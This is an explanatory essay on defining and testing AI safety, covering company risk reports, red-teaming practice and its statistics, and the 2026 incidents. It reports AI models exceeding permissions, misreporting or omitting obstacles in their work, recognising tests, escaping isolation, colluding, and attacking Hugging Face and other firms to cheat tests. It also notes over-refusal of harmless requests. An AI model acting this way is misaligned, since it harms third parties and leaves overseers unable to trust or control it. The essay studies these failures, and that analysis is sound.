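In an August risk report, Anthropic divided its case about misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) into eight claims. In one, it says that severe, pervasive misalignment it has not noticed is "very unlikely". In four supporting claims, each based on different evidence, it calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can justify a confident conclusion if they are independent. If each cut the odds to a third, four would together cut them to 1/81 of their starting value. The reduction would be much smaller if the reasons shared a weakness, and Anthropic acknowledges a possible one, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

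*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos and filtering biological requests very aggressively. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for safety, but Calvin's complaint was about what the company had promised to do in future.

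Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei announced in a November 2026 essay that Anthropic would delay pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had raised its standards for starting. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the same essay as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models. That is a different step from delaying pre-training, though a company could take both.

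The delay shows that a company can still pause after dropping a pledge to do so. However, Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, and it would not have broken a promise by carrying on. Amodei also proposed laws that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model with unacceptable risks. These laws would go well beyond the "surgical" rules in De and colleagues' sample, although Calvin had criticised an earlier draft bill from Anthropic for making it very hard for the government to block anything.

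### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Capability thresholds do not measure how a model uses its abilities. Of two equally capable models, one may be less safe because it takes actions that nobody asked for. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model largely for that kind of behaviour.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model exceeded its permissions and sometimes misreported its actions, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. The two results may be connected,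 because a model that tries harder to finish a task has more opportunities to ignore restrictions that would prevent it from finishing. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training.

Conduct had already been part of the case for releasing GPT-6 Astra, the previous version. OpenAI gave it very hard or impossible hacking tasks, with the shortcut of attacking the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of tests, and OpenAI reported that Astra never did. But in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through a target's software suppliers, according to Mint. The tests put the models in different situations, and the results suggest that good conduct in one situation is weak evidence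 of good conduct in another, which makes it difficult to set a single threshold for conduct.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company had paused training of its most capable systems after an agent got past restrictions on internet access. By the time of the release, it had resumed training and cut those systems off from the internet (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). The new model reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two tracked categories. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, so its good results are harder to trust.

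OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two things Jain had said GPT-6.1 lacked. GPT-6.2 may still be much more honest than the shelved GPT-6.1, and leaving out an obstacle is not as bad as inventing a result. But Jain's "bar", as the press reported it, was not a number. To tell whether the new model had met it or OpenAI had lowered it, an outsider would need all three models' scores on the same tests and a pass mark OpenAI had set beforehand.

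## Whether safety belongs to a model, a system or an organisation

When OpenAI decides whether a new model meets its safety standard, it assumes that a model can be safe in itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reject that assumption in their early 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without knowing where and how people will use it.

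### An email and its attachment

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write an email telling an accountant that a deadline is tonight and that she should open the attached invoice. The email is ordinary office correspondence if the attachment really is an invoice, but phishing if it is a malicious program. The model never receives the attachment, so training can't enable it to distinguish the two requests. The only way to ensure that it never helps criminals would be to make it refuse to write any emails, which would also stop honest users.

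Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also review an account's hundreds of requests together, which reveal more about the user's purpose than any single request. Such defences would be needed even if a model made only true statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading posts did 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy.

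Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They agree that it makes sense to study the model when people rely too much on a chatbot's legal or medical advice. The same is true of the bank's chatbot, because a tester can find its bad advice in Spanish by asking it the same questions in two languages. They also make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example because a model cannot determine whether the person pictured agreed.

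The best reply is that some abilities are dangerous in almost any context. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer could judge it dangerous without knowing which user was malicious, because one among millions might be enough to cause harm. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, anyone can copy the model and run it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer therefore has to consider, before publishing, every context in which someone might later use the model.

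In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that information about pathogens was already online, and that a terrorist's harder problems were obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it. That answer is weaker now. In the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also cite research showing that developers can keep a model from learning about biological threats by filtering its training data. Such a model is less useful to a terrorist in every context, but it may also be less useful to a vaccine researcher.

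The two positions are compatible if capability belongs to the model and safety does not. A chemist can say that a substance is toxic without knowing who will handle it, but whether a warehouse full of it is safe depends on the locks and the ventilation. OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra, for example, relied partly on the model's refusals, but also on separate filters and restricted access. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without those filters and restrictions, so OpenAI's conclusion about its own service would not hold for the stolen model.

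### Dobbe's case against technical safety

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology goes further and argues that the system includes more than the software around a model. He works in system safety, a branch of safety science that studies how hazards arise when equipment, people and organisations interact. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responded to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* a week after it appeared.

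That edition defined safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Dobbe thinks this definition confuses safety with reliability, which is whether a component works consistently. Drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, he argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate facial recognition system can reliably help someone persecute a minority. Airlines fly safely despite imperfect weather forecasts, because crews receive live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

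In Dobbe's example, the forecast is harmless only because a trained pilot decides how to act on it. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no human oversight, often have no such person. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent's failure can cause harm before anyone has a chance to intervene. They add that a few models support products in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to all of them. Correcting such a fault in the model may protect more people than redesigning each product. Reliability is still not the same as safety, but it matters more for agents than Dobbe's example suggests.

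Dobbe's second complaint concerns the word "unintended". The 2025 report says that malfunctions can cause serious harm even when users do not intend any, but he objects that it does not say whose intentions matter. A bank customer cannot be expected to notice that a chatbot has misstated the terms of a loan. Once developers know that their models make such mistakes, the harm is foreseeable, and he holds the companies that build and deploy the models responsible for preventing it. A defender of the word could reply that foreseeing harm is different from intending it. Car makers foresee crashes without wanting them, and assessors need some way to separate malfunctions from attacks. That reply justifies keeping the word, but it does not make the customer responsible for the harm.

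Dobbe's third complaint is about what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can build, but a programmer can keep adding features until people can no longer understand the software. When something goes wrong, commercial pressure encourages the company to patch the software instead of reconsidering its design. Dobbe regards general-purpose AI as the extreme case, because its developers cannot explain how it works and other companies adapt it to settings the developers know little about. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests using simpler models or other tools for many safety-critical jobs.

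A hospital choosing software to calculate drug doses could follow this advice. It is less helpful to the 700 million or more people who, according to Bengio and colleagues, use leading AI systems every week. A definition that makes all these systems unsafe cannot help anyone choose the least dangerous one. A company can also restore some of the missing constraints. The bank could limit its chatbot to questions about its own loans, test it on those, and pass all others to its staff.

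The 2026 edition only partly addresses Dobbe's complaints. Bengio and colleagues now define safety as a system being "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and define reliability separately. This resolves his first complaint, at least in the report's definitions. They define a malfunction as a failure to work as the "developer or user" intended, which makes it clearer whose intentions count, but they don't say who should be liable. They still define a system as models plus other components, such as a chat interface, and leave out the people who operate it.

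Bengio and colleagues concede that general-purpose AI has so many possible uses that it is very difficult to design tests for every failure. They do not say whether hospitals should therefore avoid it, since the report makes no policy recommendations. Dobbe was one of the report's informal reviewers, and the new edition is closer to him in its vocabulary than in its conclusions. System safety analysis, the approach he wants at the centre, has one entry in a table of methods.

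### Stating the limits first

A rule about where people may use a system would also give testers something to test. Manheim (2023), in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, illustrates this with a metal rod. Engineers rate a rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range, then test it at those limits to see whether it passes for a given application. Manheim argues that language models have no comparable rating. Testers can look for known faults, but no result counts as a failure unless someone has stated what a model must not do or where people must not use it. He calls such testing "meaningless" as a check on safety, and considers any model unsafe if its developer releases it without verified limits.

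One commenter on the post imagined two identical rods, only one of which is covered by a safety standard, and pointed out that a car would be equally safe with either. Manheim accepted that some things are safe whether or not anyone knows it. He then argued more narrowly that nobody can say a system is safe in some respect unless they can say what it would mean for it to be unsafe in that respect. The two rods are not a counterexample to this narrower claim, because it is about what people are entitled to claim.

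Another commenter objected that testing without a standard still produces evidence. Testers had tried and failed to get GPT-4 to do dangerous things, which is some evidence that doing so is hard. If a real danger would have given them a four-in-five chance of success, their failure cuts the odds of danger to a fifth of what they were. But the testers can only reason this way if they already know what would count as success, so the example fits Manheim's narrower claim.

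Companies have since done some of what he wanted. A capability threshold for biological weapons specifies one way in which a model could be unsafe. Before a tester could fail the chatbot for its advice in Spanish, the bank would have to write its own limit. For example, the bank might require that the chatbot explain only the bank's loans and that its error rate in Spanish be no more than one percentage point above its error rate in English.

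### Three layers of evaluation

Even a chatbot that met this limit might harm customers in ways the error rates do not show. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, proposes evaluating AI at three layers, each taking in more of the context. The paper also builds on Leveson's work.

At the capability layer, evaluators study the technical parts, including the model's outputs, training data and filters. They could measure how often the bank's chatbot makes mistakes in each language, but not whether anyone acts on them. At the human interaction layer, they study people using the system. They might find that English speakers check the chatbot's advice with a cashier, while Spanish speakers cannot because no cashier speaks Spanish. The same error rate would then harm Spanish speakers more. At the systemic impact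 layer, they study effects on institutions, the economy or the environment. If most banks in a city used the same model, its mistakes could push a neighbourhood into expensive loans, even if each bank saw only a few complaints.

Weidinger and colleagues do not rank the layers or require evaluators to complete them in order. The boundaries between layers are also gradual. For example, when a tester tries to misuse a model, the results show what the model can do, and a researcher can study human interaction in the same test by observing how much trouble the tester has. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) adopts the scheme to discuss how to evaluate language models.

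There is good evidence that the first layer is not enough. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models further trained to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found that few went beyond the capability layer.

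A developer might reply that only this layer can supply much evidence in time for a release decision. Weidinger and colleagues admit that systemic effects are hard to assess and that direct effects may not be known until people are using the product. They suggest forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies, but a company could choose the forecast that suited it. Continuing to evaluate a model at the two wider layers after release is easier to defend than requiring it to pass a test at those layers beforehand.

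### The summer 2026 incidents

These views all mainly concern harm that follows once people use a product. In July 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' servers during internal tests of the models' cybersecurity skills, according to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on a test. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that 700 joined the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

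Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests. *Anthropic reveals Claude AI model hacked three companies during tests* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributes this to a simple configuration error, and Anthropic blamed human error involving an evaluation partner. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported that agents in its own tests of the two companies' technology had invented online identities to gain improper access to real people and businesses. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that the companies' explanations were plausible but that the public could not fully verify them.

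Judging safety by dangerous capabilities would have come too late to prevent the harm, which occurred while OpenAI was testing how capable its models were. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the attack as a sign that the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities, and it says that the protections in its products would have detected the attack. The same models were therefore probably more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been in a customer's hands, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends on context.

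The incident also shows a limit of their argument. The model that writes an email cannot see the attachment, but an agent that attacks a company chooses the target and carries out the attack itself. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, some agents objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds, and others carried on in their place. At least some agents apparently had enough context to recognise a problem. Training agents to stop in such cases could have helped, even with the same weak barriers around them.

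Dobbe's distinction between reliability and safety fits the attack well. KQED points out that the models "were told to hack", though not to break into another company. They were pursuing their assigned goal with great persistence, and agents better at pursuing it could have done more damage. A system safety analysis would have considered what the agents could reach if their isolation failed, provided the analyst counted a test as a use of the system. The three layers of evaluation help less. OpenAI was already working at the capability layer, no customer was involved, and Weidinger and colleagues designed the layers to assess harm that an AI system may do, not harm that evaluating it may cause.

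Manheim's approach could have given the earliest warning, because OpenAI had set a limit that the agents were not supposed to have internet access. Engadget reports that people at the company noticed agents breaking this rule in May and blocked their access, but agents kept finding ways online through June. In early July their activity caused an outage, and the managers who dealt with it did not know that the agents had been communicating. OpenAI later admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". If the company had been required to halt the tests after any breach until it understood the cause, the tests would probably have stopped weeks before the attack. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, the engineer Daniel Alabi similarly criticises OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test, even though an agent can acquire new abilities as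 it works.

A limit only helps if someone has the knowledge and authority to act when an agent crosses it, and both depend on the organisation. An auditor visiting OpenAI in June could have checked whether reports of escaped agents reached a person who could stop the tests, without predicting what the next model would do. The auditor might also have found that the company was poor at tracing its own agents' activity. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

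In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved research problem. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do and to meet standards for how they govern themselves. They say AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure to give the agents the right goals, while security specialists saw a failure to take basic precautions. Klonick, in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), is closer to the security specialists and argues that self-serving hype about the incident steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

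It also matters which organisations the rules cover. Rules that applied only to developers might have covered OpenAI's tests and Anthropic's, though Anthropic says an outside partner was involved in its tests. They would not have covered the tests run by the AI Security Institute, a government body whose job is to study the risks of AI.

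## Red-teaming: what it tests and what a clean result shows

In many of their 2026 tests, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute tried to make a model misbehave. This is called red-teaming, a practice much older than AI. It is good at showing that a system can fail. Companies also cite it as evidence that a system is safe, which is much harder to show this way.

### From war games to chatbots

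Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, attribute the colour to the Cold War, when American "red teams" played the Soviet Union in simulations. They also mention a similar role in the Catholic Church, the Devil's Advocate, who from the thirteenth century found fault with candidates for sainthood.

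In the 1980s, America's National Security Agency began using red teams to test classified computer systems. Independent evaluators acted as attackers and identified weaknesses to fix. Security teams later extended the exercise to buildings and staff, because attackers target those too.

Some AI developers used the term "red-teaming" before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It then spread quickly, usually with a narrower meaning. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and their own observation of three public events. They found that most exercises have four steps. An organiser gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to a system, asks them to elicit undesirable behaviour from it, and uses the results to correct the system and test later models. In the third step, participants usually send messages to the model and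 adapt them to its replies.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the order, the testing is usually done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods, often in a controlled environment and with the developer's help. The flaws they look for include "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen behaviour, and risks of misuse. Under this definition, a red team could report both a chatbot that gives out instructions for a chemical weapon and one that gives worse loan advice in Spanish, but testing for only one of these problems would still count as red-teaming.

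In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) count eight mentions of red-teaming in the 2023 US executive order on AI and call the order's description of it "strikingly vague". The definition doesn't say who should take part, what resources they need, or what a developer must do about the flaws they find. The order is no longer in force, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to disclose how they carry out adversarial testing.

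### How an exercise defines safety

Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises for which they could find public reports. Five tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the sixth was the public event at DEF CON in 2023. They also reviewed 104 research papers and wrote questions for future teams to answer before, during and after an exercise. If the bank from the earlier examples worked through these questions for its chatbot, nearly every answer would define part of what the bank meant by "safe".

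The bank would first have to choose whether to test the bare model it licenses from a developer or the chatbot its customers see. A filter might catch a failure in the bare model before it reached anyone. The chatbot might also fail even if the model was sound, for instance because the bank had given it last year's interest rates. Feffer and colleagues want the team to record the exact version and the safeguards already in place, because a later update can make the result outdated.

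The bank would then need a threat model. If the bank is worried about a poisoner, the team will ask about chemicals. A team that thinks only of attackers may never consider an honest customer who writes in Spanish. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, argue that this focus on attackers comes from red-teaming's military and security background, where a threat usually means a malicious person. It can lead teams to neglect harms that arise in ordinary use, such as worse treatment of people who speak a particular dialect.

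People also disagree about which outputs are harmful. Of the 104 papers, 69 covered only risks that Feffer and colleagues consider open to disagreement, such as hate speech. Another 19 covered only risks they think everyone would reject, such as leaks of private information, while 14 covered both kinds and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues think researchers have spent too much effort on the disputed risks, but their own classification is disputable. They count phishing material as unacceptable in any situation, although Narayanan and Kapoor's invoice email shows that the same words can be innocent. Their disputed risks include bomb-making instructions, which many people would count as unacceptable too. Their more useful advice is to define a harm and justify the definition before testing for it.

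The choice of testers affects which harms anyone notices. In *Red Teaming AI*, Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) imagine three possible teams for a healthcare chatbot (engineers from a competitor, an academic laboratory, and advocates for underserved patients) and expect each to explore different concerns. A chemist testing the bank's chatbot could judge whether a recipe for a poison would work, but might miss a mistake in a Spanish answer about repayments that a Spanish-speaking borrower might notice. In the six exercises, the testers were hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or volunteers, or other language models.

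Testers with overly narrow instructions may miss harms that the organisers did not anticipate. Fazelpour and colleagues warn that a system can look fair because nobody asked the team to look for discrimination. When instructions are loose, people with little time tend to look where failures are easy to find. Anthropic told several hundred crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", and some of them kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to provoke. Crowdworkers and volunteers in the six exercises had roughly 30 to 50 minutes for a task. Two of the developers reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release. A crowdsourced exercise may therefore miss harms that take days to uncover, however many people take part.

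The testers' access should match the attacker the bank has in mind. A tester who uses the ordinary chatbot learns what a customer could make it do, while an expert who uses a version without safeguards learns what might happen if the safeguards failed. The papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed make very different assumptions about attackers. Some assume an attacker can only send messages, and others assume the attacker has a lot of computing power or can tamper with the training data.

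Before the test begins, the bank also has to decide what would count as a failure. Fazelpour and colleagues note that almost everyone would count it as a failure if a chatbot revealed a person's social security number. It is much harder to confirm that a recipe for a biological weapon would work, or to say how long a team must try before it can call an attack unsuccessful. One tester interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues described a model that answers a request for bomb-making instructions with fiction. The team would count this as a failure if it were measuring how readily the model complies, but if it were measuring the danger, it would count only accurate instructions. Another interviewee could not decide whether questions about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the place where he worked.

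Feffer and colleagues ask teams to state how much risk is acceptable for the particular flaw they are looking for. The bank might decide to accept no usable answers about chemical weapons. For loan advice, it would need to set a tolerable error rate, since human advisers make mistakes too.

Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. For one of these, Anthropic released all 38,961 of its crowdworkers' attacks so that others could use them to test their own models. None of the six organisers published the full cost. Feffer and colleagues think publishing costs is less risky than publishing examples of harm, and that the figures would help outsiders judge whether they could afford similar tests. They also want reports to list important risks that the team knowingly left out.

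The last step is deciding what to do about the results. Each of the six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold its model. Those cases are now old, and in 2026 OpenAI did shelve a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of bad results from its own tests. In the earlier cases, the usual remedy was more training, which can create new problems, such as making a model refuse harmless requests. Feffer and colleagues cite a model that would not explain how to buy a can of Coke. Whether that model is safer than one that occasionally says something offensive depends on which harms the developer counts.

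### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues write that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a display of precautions that reassures people without protecting them much. They worry that red-teaming could become a stamp of approval that a company gets by saying it has done some, without explaining what the team found or what the company fixed.

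They qualify the charge in two ways. Companies may do effective work in private, which a study of public documents cannot assess, and red-teamers in all six exercises found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The charge therefore applies to exaggerated claims about red-teaming and not to the practice itself. Six publicly reported exercises are also too few to show how common the exaggeration is.

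Feffer and colleagues reviewed comments that companies, academics and civil-society groups sent to the American standards agency NIST about the executive order. Even companies with experience of red-teaming asked for more concrete guidance. If experienced companies are unsure what red-teaming requires, a customer can't learn much from a company's bare statement that it has red-teamed its product.

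### Definitions that testers inherit

Many testers take their questions from a dataset, a ready-made collection of requests meant to provoke harmful replies, instead of writing their own. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had worked with these datasets. Twelve had created their own and ten had reused existing ones.

Researchers who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm. In Anthropic's collection, harm depends on what human raters preferred. In AdvBench, a set of 500 items, a reply is harmful if it violates the model's safety constraints. Two models could therefore swap ranks when a researcher switched datasets.

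People who select or create the questions also make decisions about harm, sometimes casually. One interviewee chose mostly questions about illegal activities because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another, studying social stigmas, kept only those that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A third removed 100 questions about copyright from an existing set because he disagreed with how its creators labelled them.

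Anthropic's collection appears to be the set of 38,961 attacks that Feffer and colleagues describe, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list it among four major datasets. The crowdworkers' preference for easy targets could therefore affect tests that other people run years later. Even researchers who have months for testing might ask the kinds of questions that crowdworkers thought of in less than an hour.

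The interviews revealed other gaps. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked only with single messages, although some harms emerge over a longer conversation. None reported working on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also found that testers often left the question of "risk for whom" unanswered, because they had a generic user in mind and did not consider, for example, children or older people.

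These findings describe academic research better than company practice. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. Companies may have broader teams and better questions. But many also use public datasets to compare models, and they would adopt the same definitions if they did not check them.

### What 300 clean trials would show

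Suppose a team makes 300 requests to the bank's chatbot and gets no harmful reply. If the chatbot failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. With a higher failure rate, the chance would be smaller. The result therefore gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the failure rate.

In general, the bound is the failure rate *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, where *n* is the number of clean trials. For large *n*, it is close to 3/*n*.

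| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But after 300 clean trials, the bank could not rule out about 10,000 failures in a million uses. The bank would need about 300,000 clean trials to show by testing alone that the chatbot met IEC 61508's target of one failure in 100,000 demands.

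Even the weaker claim requires the trials to be independent, which is often doubtful because datasets contain many versions of the same question. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees complained that most of the harmful requests in BeaverTails, a set of about 30,000 questions and answers, were rewordings of others. Suppose the bank's 300 requests were 30 ideas, each worded in ten ways, and the chatbot always treated the ten versions alike. The team would in effect have run only 30 trials, and the bound would rise to 9.5%.

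The calculation also assumes that the team recognises every failure. Large exercises produce too many replies for people to read. One interviewee, for example, helped run a competition with more than two million conversations. Testers therefore often use another language model as the judge, but some judges score the same material differently on different occasions. If a judge missed a fifth of the harmful replies, the bound after 300 apparently clean trials would be about 1.25%.

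The most important condition is that the trials resemble real use. A bank could estimate how often its chatbot misleads customers by having loan officers check 300 conversations drawn at random from its records. Red-teamers instead choose requests that they expect to break the system, so their failure rate is not an estimate of the rate among customers, and the 1% bound does not apply.

The bound on the failure rate from red-teaming may not hold in ordinary use, even if red-teaming is harsher. Engineers know that a bridge that can hold a 40-tonne lorry can hold a car because they can rank loads by weight, but there is no single scale of difficulty for requests to a chatbot. A chatbot could resist 300 attempts to obtain weapons instructions and still misstate the repayment terms in one out of every twenty conversations in Spanish. Bengio and colleagues concede this difficulty in testing general-purpose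 AI.

The bound doesn't apply to attackers either, because they learn from one another. Suppose only one request in a million would make the chatbot reveal something dangerous. If somebody found that request and published it, thousands of people could repeat it the next day. The bank would learn more from an estimate of the skill, time and money an attacker needs for a first success. Knowing that three chemists spent a month on the chatbot and obtained nothing useful helps with this estimate, even though it gives no failure rate.

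As with the testers of GPT-4, a clean result is better evidence that there is no serious flaw if the team was likely to find one. Suppose the bank starts from a 50% chance that the chatbot has a serious flaw. A clean result from a team with an 80% chance of finding such a flaw reduces that to about 17%, but a clean result from a team with a 10% chance reduces it only to about 47%. The bank could estimate the team's chances by planting known flaws in a copy of the chatbot and counting how many the team found, although planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

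All of this assumes that the chatbot behaves the same way during the test as it does with customers. That assumption is weaker for recent models, because OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. The team's evidence also covers only the version it tested, so it may no longer apply if the developer later changes the model or its filters.

### Testing more than the model

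Majumdar and colleagues think that AI red-teamers have lost sight of red-teaming's original purpose, which is to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. In their view, a red team should start before there is a model to attack, and should ask what an organisation did, or neglected to do, that could lead to failure under real conditions.

Majumdar and colleagues divide an AI system's life into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the organisation needs AI at all, and would make the people in charge say what the system must never do. Later, it would look for groups missing from the training data, monitoring that misses a slow decline in accuracy, and confusion among users when the organisation replaces the system. They still see a place for attacks on the model itself, but want those attacks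 and the wider examination to guide each other.

At the bank, such a team might have prevented the problem in Spanish without sending the chatbot any messages. It could have asked at the start which languages customers speak and whether a branch employee would be available to correct a mistake. A team that started after the chatbot was finished might find the mistakes, but by then the bank would have paid for it and announced its launch.

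This version of red-teaming helps define safety, because the team has to get the organisation to state its limits before anyone can test them. That would partly meet Manheim's demand for limits that come before testing. But the term could become too broad to be useful, since safety engineers already examine designs for hazards and managers already question business plans. If all of this counts as red-teaming, customers will learn even less than they do now from a company's statement that it has red-teamed its system.

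Majumdar and colleagues do not report a trial of their proposal. They acknowledge that it would require departments to cooperate and that suitable tools do not yet exist. They also say that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI systems, whose behaviour varies and depends on the society around them.

### Who decides what is harmful

For most commercial models, employees of the developer decide what counts as harmful. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, compare this with the early years of social media, when platforms relied on their own engineers and staff to judge which posts to remove. One informal rule was "Feel bad? Take it down". The staff often underestimated harms to women, ethnic minorities and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. Gillespie and colleagues expect AI companies to repeat such mistakes if the same sort of people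 make the decisions in private.

Their essay is not based on a new empirical study, and they say nobody knows enough about commercial red teams to be sure which harms those teams neglect. Still, the comparison gives a good reason to ask who the testers are. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Most had backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety (the field that deals with abuse on online platforms), and people with similar training may overlook the same problem.

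The testers' working conditions also affect what they can find and report. Employees usually have secure jobs, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns publicly. Crowdworkers have less protection. Some outside experts receive model access or a line on their CV instead of money, so only people who can afford to work unpaid can take part.

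Red-teaming can be distressing. A tester may have to think like a trafficker or a racist harasser, then read what the model writes in reply. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress people feel after acting against their own moral code. They found little research on red-teamers and rely mainly on studies of content moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Red-teamers' work differs in that they try to make a model produce harmful material rather than review what others have made.

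Organisers can protect testers by warning them about disturbing material, encouraging breaks and letting them decline a subject. If every tester declines to work on child abuse, a report of no failures in that area means only that nobody tested it, so organisers should record which subjects people declined. Gillespie and colleagues also caution against judging welfare by the use of support services. The organisers of the DEF CON exercise concluded that the event was safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists, but people who need help do not always ask for it.

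More than 2,000 volunteers took part in that exercise, including children and people with no programming experience. A crowd like this includes people a company would be unlikely to hire, and some of them will recognise insults or mistakes that an engineer would miss. But volunteers had time for only one task, the models were already built, and any improvement depended on whether the companies were willing to act.

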